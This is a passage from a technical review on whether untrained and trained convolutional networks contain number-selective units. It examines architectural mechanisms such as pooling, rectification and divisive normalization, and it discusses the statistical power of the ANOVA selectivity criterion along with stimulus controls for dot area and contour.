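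A unit that sums inputs that rise with number and inputs that fall with it has a stable preferred number only if those inputs still track number when the size, spacing and shape of the dots change, or if the effects of those other features happen to cancel. The model starts from monotonic units that already track number this way, so it does not explain why they do. Among tens of thousands of units, the ANOVA criterion can pick out those on which the other features have little effect, even if nothing in the network favors number.

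Random networks also contain units selective for things other than quantity. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* describes conv5 units in a randomly initialized AlexNet that responded selectively to faces when tested with faces, scrambled faces and four kinds of objects. *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* tested nine categories of objects, including monitors, beds and chairs, and also found selective units. Faces and chairs do not lie on a scale from few to many, so rising and falling responses cannot explain these units as simply as they explain number-selective ones.

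Choi treats this generality as a strength, since a single developmental process could then supply a newborn brain with many functions. The idea is attractive for a theory of development, but it limits what can be learned about number from number-selective units. A useful comparison would swap number and area in the analysis and count the units that respond to area but not detectably to number. If there were about as many of these as number-selective units, number would not be special in the network.

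A later experiment suggests that random networks mix number with other quantities. In *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on conv5 responses to decide which of two images had the higher proportion of white dots. In the critical pairs, the image with the higher proportion had fewer white dots. The classifier was right 49.9% of the time with an untrained AlexNet, which is about chance, and 60.6% of the time with one pretrained on ImageNet. Yet more of the untrained network's units were number-selective (7.7%, compared with 5.7% in the pretrained network).

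Cho and colleagues then examined how the responses of whole populations of units change with number and with proportion. In all twelve architectures they tested, the two patterns of change were more distinct after training than before. An untrained network can thus contain many units that pass the test for number even though its population responses separate number and proportion poorly. The classifier's failure suggests that random summation separates the two quantities less well than training on photographs does. The untrained responses may still have held some information about proportion, because the images in each pair differed by only one step in number and one in proportion.

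## Which architectural properties produce the tuning

A unit can prefer five dots only if some responses in the network change with the number of dots and some operation turns that change into a peak at five. A component of the network can contribute to the change without contributing to the peak. The properties that might contribute to either are local filters with shared weights, pooling, rectification, depth, the distribution of the random weights, and normalization, which divides a unit's response by the activity of its neighbors.

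### Local filters and pooling

Local filters with shared weights can produce a signal that grows with the number of dots in an image. If the dots are equal in size and lie farther apart than the width of a filter, the filter responds in nearly the same way to each dot, so each adds nearly the same amount to the sum of the filter's rectified outputs. If the background produces no output, twice as many dots produce about twice the sum. Larger dots usually change the sum too, so the signal depends on both number and size.

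A fully connected layer of random weights has no such link to number. Each unit has a separate weight for every pixel. With black pixels set to 0 and white pixels to 1, the unit sums the weights of the white pixels. When the weights are independent and average zero, the typical size of this sum is proportional to the square root of the number of white pixels, whatever their arrangement. The average activity of a large layer therefore depends only on the total white area, and thirty small dots produce the same average as one large dot with the same total area. Individual units still respond differently to the two images, and a trained classifier could use those differences.

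Random local filters have a similar limitation before pooling. If black is −0.5 and white is +0.5, as in the earlier example, every patch has the same sum of squared values. The outputs of many random filters therefore have the same bell-shaped distribution on a black patch, a white patch and the edge of a dot. As the number of dots grows, some filters respond more and others less, but these changes cancel in the average across filters.

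Max-pooling makes average activity grow with the total length of edge in the image. Inside a uniform area, a filter gives the same output at neighboring positions, so the largest output equals the others. Across the edge of a dot, the outputs differ, so the largest is higher than their average. Average pooling would not have this effect.

If this argument is right, max-pooling in an untrained AlexNet adds a rising signal that follows edges. This could be tested by replacing max-pooling with average pooling and recounting the monotonic and peaked units. The replacement should keep the same step size, because pooling also determines how much of the image a conv5 unit draws on.

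### Rectification and depth

In the summation model, a unit's response peaks at a particular number because the unit adds inputs from an earlier layer, some of which increase with number and some of which decrease. This requires at least two layers, but a single rectified unit can also have a preferred number, because its input depends on the positions of the dots.

Imagine a unit that draws on the whole image. Each dot changes its input by a random amount that depends on the dot's position, with a bell-shaped distribution, a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 4. For n dots, the input has a mean of −n and a standard deviation of 4√n. Without rectification, the average response would fall in a straight line. With rectification, the average response is 1.15 for one dot, 1.62 for six and 0.86 for thirty. The first few dots add scatter, which makes large positive inputs more common. As more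 dots arrive, the falling mean outweighs the scatter and positive inputs become rare. If m is the mean effect of one dot and s its standard deviation, the response peaks at about

n = 0.37 s² / m².

But this unit is tuned to total dot area rather than number. If its weights are independent, doubling the area of each dot doubles both m and s², which halves the preferred number and so leaves the preferred total area unchanged. Rectification and scatter are enough to produce a peak, but not to keep it at the same number when the dots change size.

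Additional layers repeat the random mixing and could make peaks more common. In the trained network of Nasr and colleagues, the share of units that met their narrow definition of monotonic fell over the last three layers, which is consistent with later layers combining monotonic responses into other shapes. But comparing layers within one network doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because units in later layers receive input from larger parts of the image. A better comparison would use networks of different depths whose last-layer units receive input from equally large parts of the image.

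### The distribution of the random weights

If the weights average zero, changing only the width of their distribution cannot change the number of selective units in a network with rectification, max-pooling and no bias terms. In such a network, doubling every weight in one layer doubles every response in that layer and the layers above it, so doubling the weights in all five convolutional layers multiplies the conv5 responses by 32. This scaling doesn't change any unit's preferred number or any result of the ANOVA, which compares one source of variation in a unit's responses with another.

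The width of the weight distribution can matter if the network has bias terms, which do not grow with the weights, or normalization with a constant in the divisor. It also matters if the weights have a nonzero mean, in which case the effect depends on their variation relative to that mean. In the extreme case, where every weight in a layer equals the same positive number, all the layer's feature maps are identical blurred copies of its input, and no unit can differ from its neighbors in the balance of rising and falling inputs. Narrowing the distribution one layer at a time, with its mean held fixed, would show where in the network the variation is needed.

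The shape of the weight distribution also seems to matter little, since Zhang and Wu's uniform and normal weights gave similar average tuning curves. Their uniform distribution has a standard deviation of 0.058 and their normal one a width parameter of 0.05. If that parameter is also a standard deviation, the two distributions differed mainly in shape. With the uniform weights, 12.8% of the last layer's units were number-selective, compared with 9.6% in the trained network of Nasr and colleagues. Jang and colleagues also found tuned units after shuffling AlexNet's trained weights, which preserved a third distribution shape, the one produced by training.

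This insensitivity is unsurprising, because a unit deep in the network sums hundreds or thousands of weighted inputs, and such sums tend toward a bell-shaped distribution whether the individual weights are uniform or normal. The percentages of number-selective units in two experiments on AlexNets with newly drawn weights are also close. Kim and colleagues found 8.52%, and Cho and colleagues, who used a normal distribution scaled to each unit's number of inputs, found 7.7%. All these percentages also depend on the number of test images, so small differences between them mean little.

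### A number signal from designed filters

AlexNet combines so many mechanisms that its results do not show which of them matter for number. *A visual sense of number emerges from divisive normalization* (Park and Huber, 2022) uses a simpler model, with only one layer and no learning. Its center-surround filters are designed rather than random. Each has positive weights in the middle and negative weights around them, so it responds most to a bright spot of matching size on a dark background. The simulations in *An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense* also start from fixed filters of this general kind, because cells with similar responses seem to develop independently of sensory experience.

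The filter is the difference between a narrow and a wide Gaussian:

G(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²) / 2σ²) / 2πσ² − exp(−(x² + y²) / 2K²σ²) / 2πK²σ².

Park and Huber set K to 1.6 and used six filter sizes, with σ equal to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels, which gives 240,000 units for an image of 200 × 200 pixels. They rescaled each filter so that its positive weights add up to 1 and its negative weights to −1. Without rectification, each filter's outputs would therefore sum to zero over the whole image, apart from border effects. Rectification is essential to the model's summed signal because it sets the negative outputs to zero and leaves a positive total.

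The rectified output D, which Park and Huber call the driving input, then goes through divisive normalization. For the unit at position i with filter size k, the normalized response is

R(i, k) = D(i, k)^γ / (c + Σ η(i, j, k) D(j, m)^γ).

The sum runs over all positions j and all six filter sizes m. The weight η(i, j, k) = exp(−d(i, j) / r(k)) shrinks with the distance d between positions i and j. The reach r(k) was twice the filter's σ in the main simulations, so larger filters had larger neighborhoods. The exponent γ, set to 2, increases the advantage of strong inputs over weak ones, and the constant c, set to 1, prevents division by zero.

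Neuroscientists have found divisive normalization in many species and brain systems and attribute it to inhibition between neighboring cells. In Park and Huber's model the normalization is graded, so each dot still activates many units of different sizes. An earlier model by Dehaene and Changeux (1993) used much stronger competition, in which the filter that best matched a dot suppressed the others, so total activity amounted to a count of dots.

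### Why the summed response follows number

Park and Huber tested the model with images of 5 to 20 white dots on black, using 100 images for each of 35 combinations of number, size and spacing. Size and spacing are defined here so that all three properties can vary independently. Size is the area of one dot multiplied by the total area of all dots. Spacing is the area of the circular field containing the dots multiplied by the field area per dot. If the number of dots quadruples while size and spacing stay fixed, each dot's area halves, while the total area and the field area double.

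Before normalization, the summed response of all units depended equally on number and size, and very little on spacing. A measure of total area behaves the same way, because total area is proportional to the square root of the product of number and size. Using several filter sizes canceled most of the effect of spacing, but not the effect of size. Small filters respond more when dots are far apart, because a neighboring dot then does not fall on the negative surround, while large filters respond more when dots are close together, because a cluster fills the positive center.

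Normalization removed most of the size effect. A large dot activates filters of its own size and also small filters along its edge, which increases both the driving input and the divisor. In a simplified case, all the units that respond to one dot share a divisor, and no other dot contributes to it. If E is the sum of D^γ over these units, the dot's total response is E / (1 + E). Raising E from 9 to 36 raises the response only from 0.90 to 0.97. Each dot therefore contributes a similar amount whatever its size, and the total grows with the number of dots.

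A regression of the normalized response on the logarithms of number, size and spacing gave coefficients of 13.68, 1.541 and 0.7809, respectively. Doubling the number increased the response by about 58% of its average, doubling the size by 6% and doubling the spacing by 3%. The pattern was similar for other values of r and γ.

The coefficients also show that the model does more than add up the dots' perimeters. With these definitions, total perimeter is proportional to number^(3/4) × size^(1/4), so a response that followed perimeter alone would depend about three times as strongly on number as on size. The actual ratio was nearly nine to one. This comparison does not rule out contrast energy, another proposed explanation.

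The normalized response grew by roughly the same amount each time the number of items doubled. Park and Huber point out that a decision process with a constant amount of noise would then produce Weber's law.

### Where the model works and where it weakens

The model also reproduced human errors only with normalization. People underestimate the number of dots when the dots are irregularly spaced, grouped in pairs or unequal in size. With normalization, the model's response was 6.0% lower for irregular than for regular arrays, 3.0% lower for grouped than for ungrouped dots, and 5.9% lower for strongly unequal dots than for equal ones. In irregular and grouped arrays, nearby dots increase each other's divisors, which lowers the response. With unequal dots, the larger area of some dots raises the response less than the smaller area of others lowers it. Without normalization, the underestimation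 disappeared or reversed.

The balance between filter sizes depends on the images. In the published reviews of *A visual sense of number emerges from divisive normalization*, the referee David Burr asked for a test at the extremes, and Park and Huber responded by simulating 90 to 360 tiny, densely packed dots. The table gives the change in response for each doubling, as a fraction of the average response.

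| Images | Number | Size | Spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 20 dots | 0.577 | 0.065 | 0.032 |
| 90 to 360 tiny dots | 0.409 | 0.196 | 0.149 |

Number still had the largest effect in the dense images, but its effect was only about twice that of size. The dots were too small for any filter to respond to their edges separately, so filters of different sizes compensated for each other less. The model also has equal numbers of small and large filters, although the visual system probably has fewer large ones.

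A later test supports the role of normalization in people. Croteau, Fornaciai and colleagues (2024), in *The divisive normalization model of visual number sense*, confirmed that observers underestimate the number of items in an array when the items differ in area or orientation. The original model reproduced the effect of area, but it reproduced the effect of orientation only after the researchers added a second layer of Gabor filters, which respond to stripes at a particular angle. The model therefore predicted that orientation would affect a later stage of visual processing. Brain recordings from 42 people showed that the two effects differ in timing and distribution over the scalp, as predicted. The researchers conclude that normalization is the essential mechanism, and say they used center-surround filters because these suit dots.

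None of these results directly explains number-selective units. In Park and Huber's model, the sum over all units tracks number, and it rises throughout the tested range. Producing a preferred number would take another stage, such as units that combine this signal with one that falls as number increases or one that has a different threshold. The model could therefore supply the monotonic inputs that the summation model assumes, and it explains why those inputs could stay similar when dot size and spacing change.

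### Normalization in random networks

AlexNet contains a form of divisive normalization, which a referee of Park and Huber's paper called "very similar" to theirs. The equations are similar, but the divisors include different units. In AlexNet, as in the network of Nasr and colleagues, the divisor includes the activity of units at the same position in neighboring feature maps. Park and Huber's divisor also includes activity at neighboring positions.

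Normalization at a single position limits how much that position can contribute, but a large dot covers more positions than a small one, so its total contribution can still be larger. To equalize the two, the divisor has to include activity from across the whole dot. A random network also has no orderly set of small and large center-surround filters, so nothing in its design ensures that the effects of spacing cancel.

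Inhibition between units may nevertheless help in a network with random weights. In *Role of Lateral Inhibition on Visual Number Sense*, Zhou, Chen and Wang (2022) built a network of mutually inhibiting units with untrained random weights. Its number-selective units reproduced the distance and size effects, and the researchers concluded that lateral inhibition can produce number sense without learning. These effects are weak evidence for inhibition in particular, since any population of units with suitably compressed tuning curves would show them. Testing the same random weights without inhibition would show how much the inhibition contributes.

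### Comparing whole architectures

Some networks differ from AlexNet in almost every component. Residual networks (ResNets) add shortcuts that carry a layer's input past later layers. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and update each patch using information from all the others. The Swin transformer restricts this exchange to local windows and merges patches from layer to layer.

*Evaluating Visual Number Discrimination in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) compares a ResNet, a vision transformer, a Swin transformer and a small fully connected network on a number task adapted from research on animals and children. Swin and the ResNet, which have more image-specific structure built in, did best. Swin also matched human and animal data in more conditions than the ResNet did, which the paper attributes to Swin's hierarchical design. This ranking agrees with the argument that local processing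 helps separate number from area. But the networks had learned the task from examples, so the ranking may not predict which of them would contain number-selective units before training.

Cho and colleagues included untrained residual networks and transformers in their comparison of twelve architectures, but for these networks they analyzed the responses of whole populations. Replacing AlexNet with a transformer also changes the filters, pooling, depth and normalization at once, so any of them could cause a difference in tuning. Removing only the pooling or only the normalization from an untrained AlexNet would be more informative, especially with separate counts of monotonic and peaked units.

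## Statistical retests with more images

The share of units that count as number-selective depends on both the network and how many images the experimenter shows. In 2020, Zhang and Wu repeated the test of Nasr and colleagues with more and more images, and the share in a network trained on photographs fell from 9.6% to zero. They concluded that the original finding was a statistical error, as were the selective units in random networks. Their counts are good evidence that the units also respond to things other than number, but poor evidence that they passed the test by chance.

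### The retest

Zhang and Wu used the same architecture, dot images and ANOVA criterion as Nasr and colleagues. They varied only the number of images per condition, raising it in steps from 5 to 100. There are 48 conditions, one for each combination of numerosity and stimulus set, so the original 336 images amount to 7 per condition, and 80 per condition makes 3,840.

In the network trained on photographs, 9.6% of the last layer's units passed the test with 7 images per condition, about 2% with 20, and none with 80. In the same architecture with random weights, 12.8% passed with the original number of images, but this share also dropped quickly as the researchers added images, until too few units passed to support any claim about number.

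Zhang and Wu used the random network as a control. They argued that if a test finds number-selective units in an untrained network, passing that test is not evidence of a number sense. In 2021, Kim and colleagues presented the same kind of observation as a discovery about how number sense might begin.

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS published Zhang and Wu's paper along with reports from its four reviewers. One reviewer called the random network a clever control. Another asked whether it was so unreasonable to think that a convolutional architecture alone could support some estimation of number. If it could, selective units in a random network would be a genuine result. The random network cannot settle this disagreement, because both sides expect it to contain units that pass the selectivity test. The stronger part of the criticism is that fewer units pass when tested with more images,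 and how to interpret this drop depends on why the units stopped passing.

### What chance would produce

Zhang and Wu attribute the original 9.6% to testing 37,632 units with only 336 images, or 112 units per image. But the ANOVA tests each unit separately, so the chance of an error on any one unit does not depend on the number of units in the layer. A larger layer only increases the total number of errors.

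The expected number of errors is easy to estimate. Suppose that a unit's responses are pure noise. Numerosity will reach p < 0.01 once in a hundred times, and stimulus set and the interaction will each stay above 0.01 in 99 cases out of a hundred. When every condition has the same number of images, these three outcomes are nearly independent, so the unit passes with a probability of

0.01 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0098.

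That is about 369 of the layer's 37,632 units, far fewer than the 3,601 that passed in the trained network or the roughly 4,800 in the random one.

Adding images does not reduce the 0.98% of pure-noise units expected to pass, because the threshold of 0.01 fixes the error rate at any sample size. If the layer had contained only noise, about 369 units would still have passed the retest with 80 images per condition, but Zhang and Wu found none. Units that never respond cannot pass, which lowers the expected number somewhat, but not to zero.

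The count fell below the level expected from noise because the units responded systematically to other properties of the dots, such as their size, spacing or shape, as well as to their number. With 80 images per condition, practically every unit that varied with number also showed a detectable effect of stimulus set or an interaction.

One NeurIPS reviewer noted that Zhang and Wu had not corrected for multiple tests, and estimated that 1% of the selective units were false positives. However, the 1% rate applies to all the units tested. If most of the layer were noise, there would be about 369 false positives, roughly a tenth of the 3,601 selective units.

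The usual correction, a stricter threshold for each p-value, would remove false positives from the numerosity condition but make the other two conditions easier to meet, because a unit meets those when its p-values are not significant. Cho and colleagues, who used the same criterion in 2026, state that their p-values are uncorrected.

### Why more images disqualify units

A unit can pass because the experiment has too few images to detect the unit's dependence on stimulus set. A test's power, the probability that it detects an effect of a given size, grows with the number of images.

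The effect size f is the standard deviation of the unit's average responses to the three stimulus sets, divided by the standard deviation of its responses within a condition (the scatter). Statisticians usually call f = 0.1 a small effect. At that size, if the three averages are evenly spaced, the highest and lowest differ by about a quarter of the scatter.

The ANOVA summarizes each effect in a ratio, F, which averages about 1 if the effect does not exist. If it does, the average for N images is roughly

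F ≈ 1 + N f² / d,

where d is the effect's degrees of freedom. Stimulus set has 2, one fewer than the number of sets. With 336 images, F averages about 2.7 but has to exceed 4.7 for significance at 0.01, so the test usually misses the effect. With 3,840 images, F averages about 20 and has to exceed only 4.6.

The interaction has 15 × 2 = 30 degrees of freedom, which makes an effect of the same size harder to detect. The table gives the power for a unit with f = 0.1 for both effects, and the probability that neither is detected, in which case the unit counts as unaffected by stimulus set.

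| Images per condition | Total images | Finds the set effect | Finds the interaction | Misses both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 336 | 16% | 3% | 82% |
| 20 | 960 | 59% | 12% | 36% |
| 80 | 3,840 | over 99.9% | 89% | under 0.1% |

Now suppose that number affects the same unit much more strongly, with f = 0.5, so that it accounts for 25 times as much of the variation in the unit's responses as stimulus set does. The unit will almost always meet the numerosity condition, even with 336 images. It will therefore pass the whole criterion about four times in five with 7 images per condition and almost never with 80. A retest with more images can disqualify units that respond mainly to number.

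The units that dropped out were not necessarily of this kind. If the set effects and interactions in the trained network had been no larger than in this example, at least 4% of the layer should still have passed with 20 images per condition, but only about 2% did. Many of the original units must therefore have depended on stimulus set more strongly than the unit in the example, unless the rectified responses distort the analysis badly.

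The percentages don't measure how selective each unit is. The NeurIPS reviewer who raised the issue of multiple tests also asked for an effect size for each unit: "How number selective are these units?"

### A network that passes with many images

The criterion would be useless if every unit in every network failed it when tested with enough images. To see whether any network could pass, Zhang and Wu trained the same architecture to sort dot images into the 16 numerosities. They used 9,600 images, 200 for each condition, and the trained network classified 95.6% of new images of the same kinds correctly.

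In the main test, 68.4% of this network's last-layer units were number-selective, and about 60% still passed with 100 images per condition. So a unit can pass with many images if its response is unaffected by the differences between the stimulus sets. Training had rewarded this, since the network had to give the same answer for the same number in all three sets.

Zhang and Wu then tested the network on images whose dots varied 50% more in size. Accuracy fell to 64.2%. The share of selective units now declined steadily as the number of images grew and reached zero at 100 images per condition.

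This last result also limits what their main finding can show. The network had no number-selective units, yet it picked the right one of 16 numbers almost two-thirds of the time, compared with 6% for guessing. A layer without such units, in a random network or any other, may therefore still carry information about number. The NeurIPS reviewer who asked for effect sizes made a similar point, arguing that number sense is an ability a network could have without any tuned units. The reviewer said the researchers should therefore have trained a simple classifier on the whole layer's responses.

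Zhang and Wu also found that this network still recognized 1, 2 and 4 dots reliably when the dot sizes changed. They compared this with subitizing, the human ability to see at a glance how many items a very small set contains. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that they had changed only the size of the dots, and said their claim overreached in the same way as the work Zhang and Wu were criticizing. The network also had no category for 3, so it could not mistake 2 or 4 dots for 3, as a person could.

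The network trained on photographs had a similar exception. Its units that preferred 1, 2 or 4 kept distinct tuning curves when the number of images rose, and Zhang and Wu recommended studying them further. The case against number-selective units is therefore weakest for very small numbers, which made up a large part of the original finding.

### Peaks that come from sorting

Averaged tuning curves were the other reason to compare these units with number neurons. Averaging the curves of units that share a preferred numerosity produces a peak even from noise, and the size of this artificial peak can be calculated.

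Suppose again that a unit's responses are pure noise. With 7 images in each of three stimulus sets, its average response to each numerosity comes from 21 images. The largest of the 16 averages will lie, on average, 1.77 standard errors above the unit's true mean. If we combine the noise units whose largest average fell at 8 dots, their average curve will have a peak of that height at 8, and the other 15 points will lie 0.12 standard errors below the true mean. Rescaling the curve to run from 0 to 1, as Zhang and Wu did, makes this peak look as tall as a real one.

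Noise that is independent from one number to the next produces an artificial peak that is a single spike with flat sides. A gradual decline on both sides means that the unit's responses to neighboring numbers are related. That would be true of a unit that responds to number, but also of one that responds to contour length or anything else that changes smoothly as dots are added. Sorting units by preferred numerosity can also sharpen a curve that has no clear peak. If many units respond equally to 10 through 20 dots, each will get a preferred numerosity in that range by chance, and each group's average will peak at that group's preferred number.

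Choosing a unit's preferred numerosity with one batch of images and drawing its tuning curve with another removes the artificial peak that noise creates. The noise in the two batches is independent, so units that only seemed selective because of noise average out to a flat line, while a real preference appears again. Kim and colleagues' check on new images uses this principle. Adding images also shrinks the artificial peak, but slowly. Going from 7 to 80 images per condition still leaves it at 30% of its original height.

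### Counts published after the criticism

Kim and colleagues found 8.52% of units to be number-selective in a random AlexNet. This figure is hard to interpret because it comes from a single sample size, so it doesn't show whether the share would hold steady or fall toward zero with more images. Zhang and Wu retested with a series of sample sizes, but only on the architecture of Nasr and colleagues.

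A later experiment appears to contradict the criticism. In the retest, using 20 images per condition had reduced the share of number-selective units to about 2%. Nasr and Nieder (2021), in *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, used 40 images per condition and still found that 10.47% of units were number-selective in their trained network and 16.91% before training. The second figure is an average over 100 sets of random weights, so it does not depend on a single set.

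But this experiment covered only five numerosities, from 0 to 4. Its 15 conditions contained 600 images, a total that Zhang and Wu's design would reach with about 12 or 13 images per condition. The power to detect an effect of stimulus set depends more on the total number of images than on the number per condition. With 600 images, the test would detect a set effect of f = 0.1 only about a third of the time.

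Two other features of the design made the test easier to pass. An image with no dots is the same dark background in every stimulus set, so the sets could not differ at zero. Nasr and Nieder also added random noise to the output of every convolutional unit, because the network would otherwise have responded identically to every blank image. The noise increased the scatter, which hides small effects of stimulus set. Their percentages are therefore compatible with the steep decline Zhang and Wu observed.

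Nasr and Nieder do not cite the criticism, which had appeared the year before, or address the argument about sample size. Neither do Cho and colleagues, although their group includes Jang, who co-authored the 2021 study by Kim and colleagues.

In all three comparisons below, the published percentage of selective units is higher for random weights than for weights trained on photographs. The argument about power may explain this too.

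| Source of the untrained figure | Random weights | Trained on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Wu | 12.8% | 9.6% (Nasr and colleagues) |
| Nasr and Nieder | 16.91% | 10.47% |
| Cho and colleagues | 7.7% | 5.7% |

It would be surprising if training on photographs made a network worse at representing number, and other measures suggest that training improves it. Cho and colleagues found that the selective units were more sharply tuned after training, with an average selectivity index of 0.948 compared with 0.569 before. Nasr and Nieder found that the average responses of selective units were much more variable in the untrained network, with an average standard error of 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.043 in the trained network. They described the untrained network's representation of number as less mature. Its units' preferred numerosities also clustered at the two ends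 of the range, which they took as a sign of many monotonic units.

Greater variability could itself raise the count of number-selective units. A test with 336 images detects a set effect of f = 0.2 about 77% of the time. If the scatter in a unit's responses doubles while its set averages stay the same, f drops to 0.1 and the test detects the effect only 16% of the time. The noisier unit is more likely to pass because the test is more likely to miss its set effect, provided its number effect is still strong enough to reach significance. The criterion can thus favor random weights simply because their units are noisier. This explanation is untested, but researchers could check it by comparing effect sizes in the two kinds of network.

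### Everyday objects instead of dots

Brandes and colleagues considered a different explanation for the disappearing units: a network trained on photographs might represent number only in images that resemble its training data, which white dots on a dark background do not. They therefore used computer-generated pictures of everyday objects, such as bottles, milk cartons and donuts, for both training and testing.

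They trained three kinds of network with the same eight-layer backbone, modeled on that of Nasr and colleagues. One kind learned to name the objects, one learned to report their number, and one learned both. Three datasets replaced the stimulus sets. In the first, the objects shrank as their number grew, so their total area stayed constant. The second contained the same objects without this adjustment, and the third contained ten objects the networks had not seen.

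The test used 16,000 images, or 1,000 per numerosity. Zhang and Wu's test with 80 images per condition used 240 per numerosity. With 16,000 images, the analysis would detect a set effect as small as f = 0.03 about four times in five. An effect of that size accounts for less than a tenth as much variation as f = 0.1.

| What the network learned | Number-selective units | Share of 37,632 |
|---|---|---|
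| Objects | 147 | 0.39% |
| Number | 19 | 0.05% |
| Both | 71 | 0.19% |

All three counts are below the 369 expected from noise, so here too the units' responses must have depended on the dataset. The few units that passed did not cover the number range. More than 70% of those in the object and combined networks preferred 1, and all those in the number network preferred 28 or 30.

The number of selective units bore little relation to how well the networks judged number. The object network had the most selective units but judged number poorly, even when the researchers trained a new classifier on each of its layers. The number network had only 19 selective units but judged number well, scoring 0.64 on familiar objects on an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. The combined network scored 0.69. Both did worse on unfamiliar objects, but the drop was moderate enough for Brandes and colleagues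 to conclude that the networks generalized. They suggest that such networks represent number in patterns of activity across many units.

The number network's 0.05% is far below the roughly 60% in Zhang and Wu's number-trained network, and the number of images probably explains only part of the gap. Zhang and Wu measured the 60% on the same three kinds of dot images they had trained the network on, and it fell to zero when the dot sizes varied more widely. Brandes and colleagues included unfamiliar objects in their test, so a unit failed if its response changed noticeably with the new shapes.

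Brandes and colleagues trained all three of their networks, so their experiment provides no direct evidence about untrained ones. It does show that the criterion can miss nearly all the information about number in a network. A random network in which few units meet the criterion may therefore still carry a number signal. Even if many units meet it with 336 images, they may also respond to properties other than number.

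### A better criterion

A more informative test would report how strongly each unit depends on number and on stimulus set, as well as whether each effect is significant. The standard measure is the share of variance that an effect accounts for, called eta squared:

η² = variation due to the effect / total variation.

In the earlier example, where f was 0.5 for number and 0.1 for both stimulus set and the interaction, number accounts for about 20% of the variation and each of the others for less than 1%. Using more images makes estimates of these shares more precise without systematically shifting them toward zero or toward values that would fail a unit. In the 80-image retest, the shares would distinguish units that depend slightly on dot size from those that depend on it heavily.

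To show that a unit is unaffected by stimulus set, researchers would also need an equivalence test. They choose in advance the largest difference between sets that they would ignore, and the unit passes only if the data rule out a larger one. A common version uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference above the upper limit and one to rule out a difference below the lower limit.

Under this rule, adding images would make the example unit more likely to pass. Suppose the limit is half the scatter. The two stimulus sets whose averages differ most are about a quarter of the scatter apart. With 7 images per condition, each set contains 112 images, and the standard error of the difference is 0.134 times the scatter. At a threshold of 0.01, the unit passes only if the observed difference is below 0.19 times the scatter, which happens about 34% of the time. With 80 images per condition,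 the cutoff rises to 0.41 times the scatter, and the unit passes almost every time. Under the ANOVA criterion, the same increase in images reduced its chances from 82% to almost nothing.

The limit is a matter of judgment, and almost any unit would pass a loose one. It would make sense to base it on the unit's tuning, for instance by requiring that changing the stimulus set alter the response by no more than a tenth of the difference between the highest and lowest points on the unit's tuning curve. The same requirement would have to apply to the shape of the curve, because a unit can have the same average response in all three sets and still peak at 4 dots in one and 12 in another.

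The last element is to measure tuning on held-out images, using one batch to find a unit's preferred numerosity and another to plot its tuning curve. A stricter version would find the preferred numerosity in one stimulus set and plot the curve from the other two. A peak caused by noise would then disappear, and a peak that depended on dot size or contour length would usually move to a different number.

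## Tests that separate number from other visual quantities

Testing a unit on more images can show that it responds to something besides number only if that other quantity does not always change in step with number. This is hard to arrange with dots because geometry ties their number to their area, outline and layout. Holding one of these constant while number varies forces another to change.

### Why fixing one quantity frees another

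Suppose an image contains n equal circular dots of radius r. Their total area is A = πnr² and their total contour length is C = 2πnr. Dividing the square of the contour length by the area eliminates the radius:

n = C² / 4πA.

Two images contain the same number of dots if they have the same total dot area and total contour, and the dots within each image are circles of equal size. An experimenter who varies the number of such dots can therefore hold total area or total contour constant, but not both.

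In Nasr and colleagues' area-and-density set, the dots have a total area of 1,200 pixels. At that area, four equal dots are each 19.5 pixels in diameter and have a total contour of 246 pixels. With sixteen dots, the diameter halves to 9.8 pixels and the contour doubles to 491. The amount of white in the image stays the same, but filters that respond to edges have twice as much edge to respond to. The table shows how each quantity changes when the number rises from 4 to 16.

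| Held constant | Diameter of each dot | Total area | Total contour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot size | unchanged | × 4 | × 4 |
| Total area | × 1/2 | unchanged | × 2 |
| Total contour | × 1/4 | × 1/4 | unchanged |

The formula doesn't apply to unequal or non-circular items, but they introduce a new cue. One dot with a radius of 19.3 pixels and fifteen with a radius of 1.4 have the same total area and contour as four dots with a radius of 10. A unit could then tell the images apart by how much the dots differ in size. Four rectangles can match sixteen circles in total area and contour, but only if they are about ten times as long as they are wide, which makes shape a cue.

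Similarly, the number of dots equals their density multiplied by the area of the field they occupy, so adding dots must increase the density, the field area, or both.

Researchers therefore control for different quantities in different image sets. *Computer Vision Modeling of the Development of Geometric and Numerical Concepts* (2025), which compares vision models with people, uses one set with constant total area and another with constant total circumference. If a model's responses follow number in both sets, neither quantity alone can explain the result.

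### What the three standard sets leave free

The three sets that Nasr and colleagues introduced, which later work on untrained networks adopted in similar form, leave different cues free to vary.

| Stimulus set | Held constant | Free to change with number |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Dot size | Total area, total contour, dots per unit area, extent of the array |
| Area-and-density | Total area, average distance between dots | Dot size, total contour, dots per unit area |
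| Shape-and-hull | Outline around the whole array | Total area, total contour, dots per unit area |

The area-and-density set controls density only in a limited sense. The average distance between pairs of dots is constant, so the array stays about the same size as dots are added. The number of dots per unit area therefore rises almost in proportion to the number of dots, and neighboring dots are closer together.

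None of the three sets holds total contour constant. Between 1 and 30 dots, the contour grows from about 44 to 1,319 pixels in the standard set and from 123 to 673 in the area-and-density set. A unit that follows contour will therefore respond more strongly as number increases in both sets, but at different rates, and with 7 images per condition the ANOVA can miss that difference. A fourth set with constant contour would test for such units more directly, because their response would not rise with number in that set.

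### Varying number, size and spacing independently

Experimenters can also let all the cues vary and estimate how much each one matters. They do this with measures of size and spacing that can vary independently of number, the same measures Park and Huber used to test their normalization model.

Varying number independently of size and spacing still changes other visual cues. If the number of dots quadruples while size and spacing stay fixed, total contour grows 2.8-fold. But the images also vary in size while number stays fixed, and a unit or observer that relies on area or contour will respond to that change.

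*The number sense is an emergent property of a deep convolutional neural network* (DeWind, 2019) defines number-selective units as those whose activity varies with number but not with size or spacing. DeWind found such units in a network trained to recognize objects. The network's ability to tell numbers apart also closely followed the curves that describe human and animal performance. DeWind attributed this number sense to some combination of the architecture and the demands of object recognition. The abstract reports no test of an untrained network, which would be needed to separate the effects of architecture and training.

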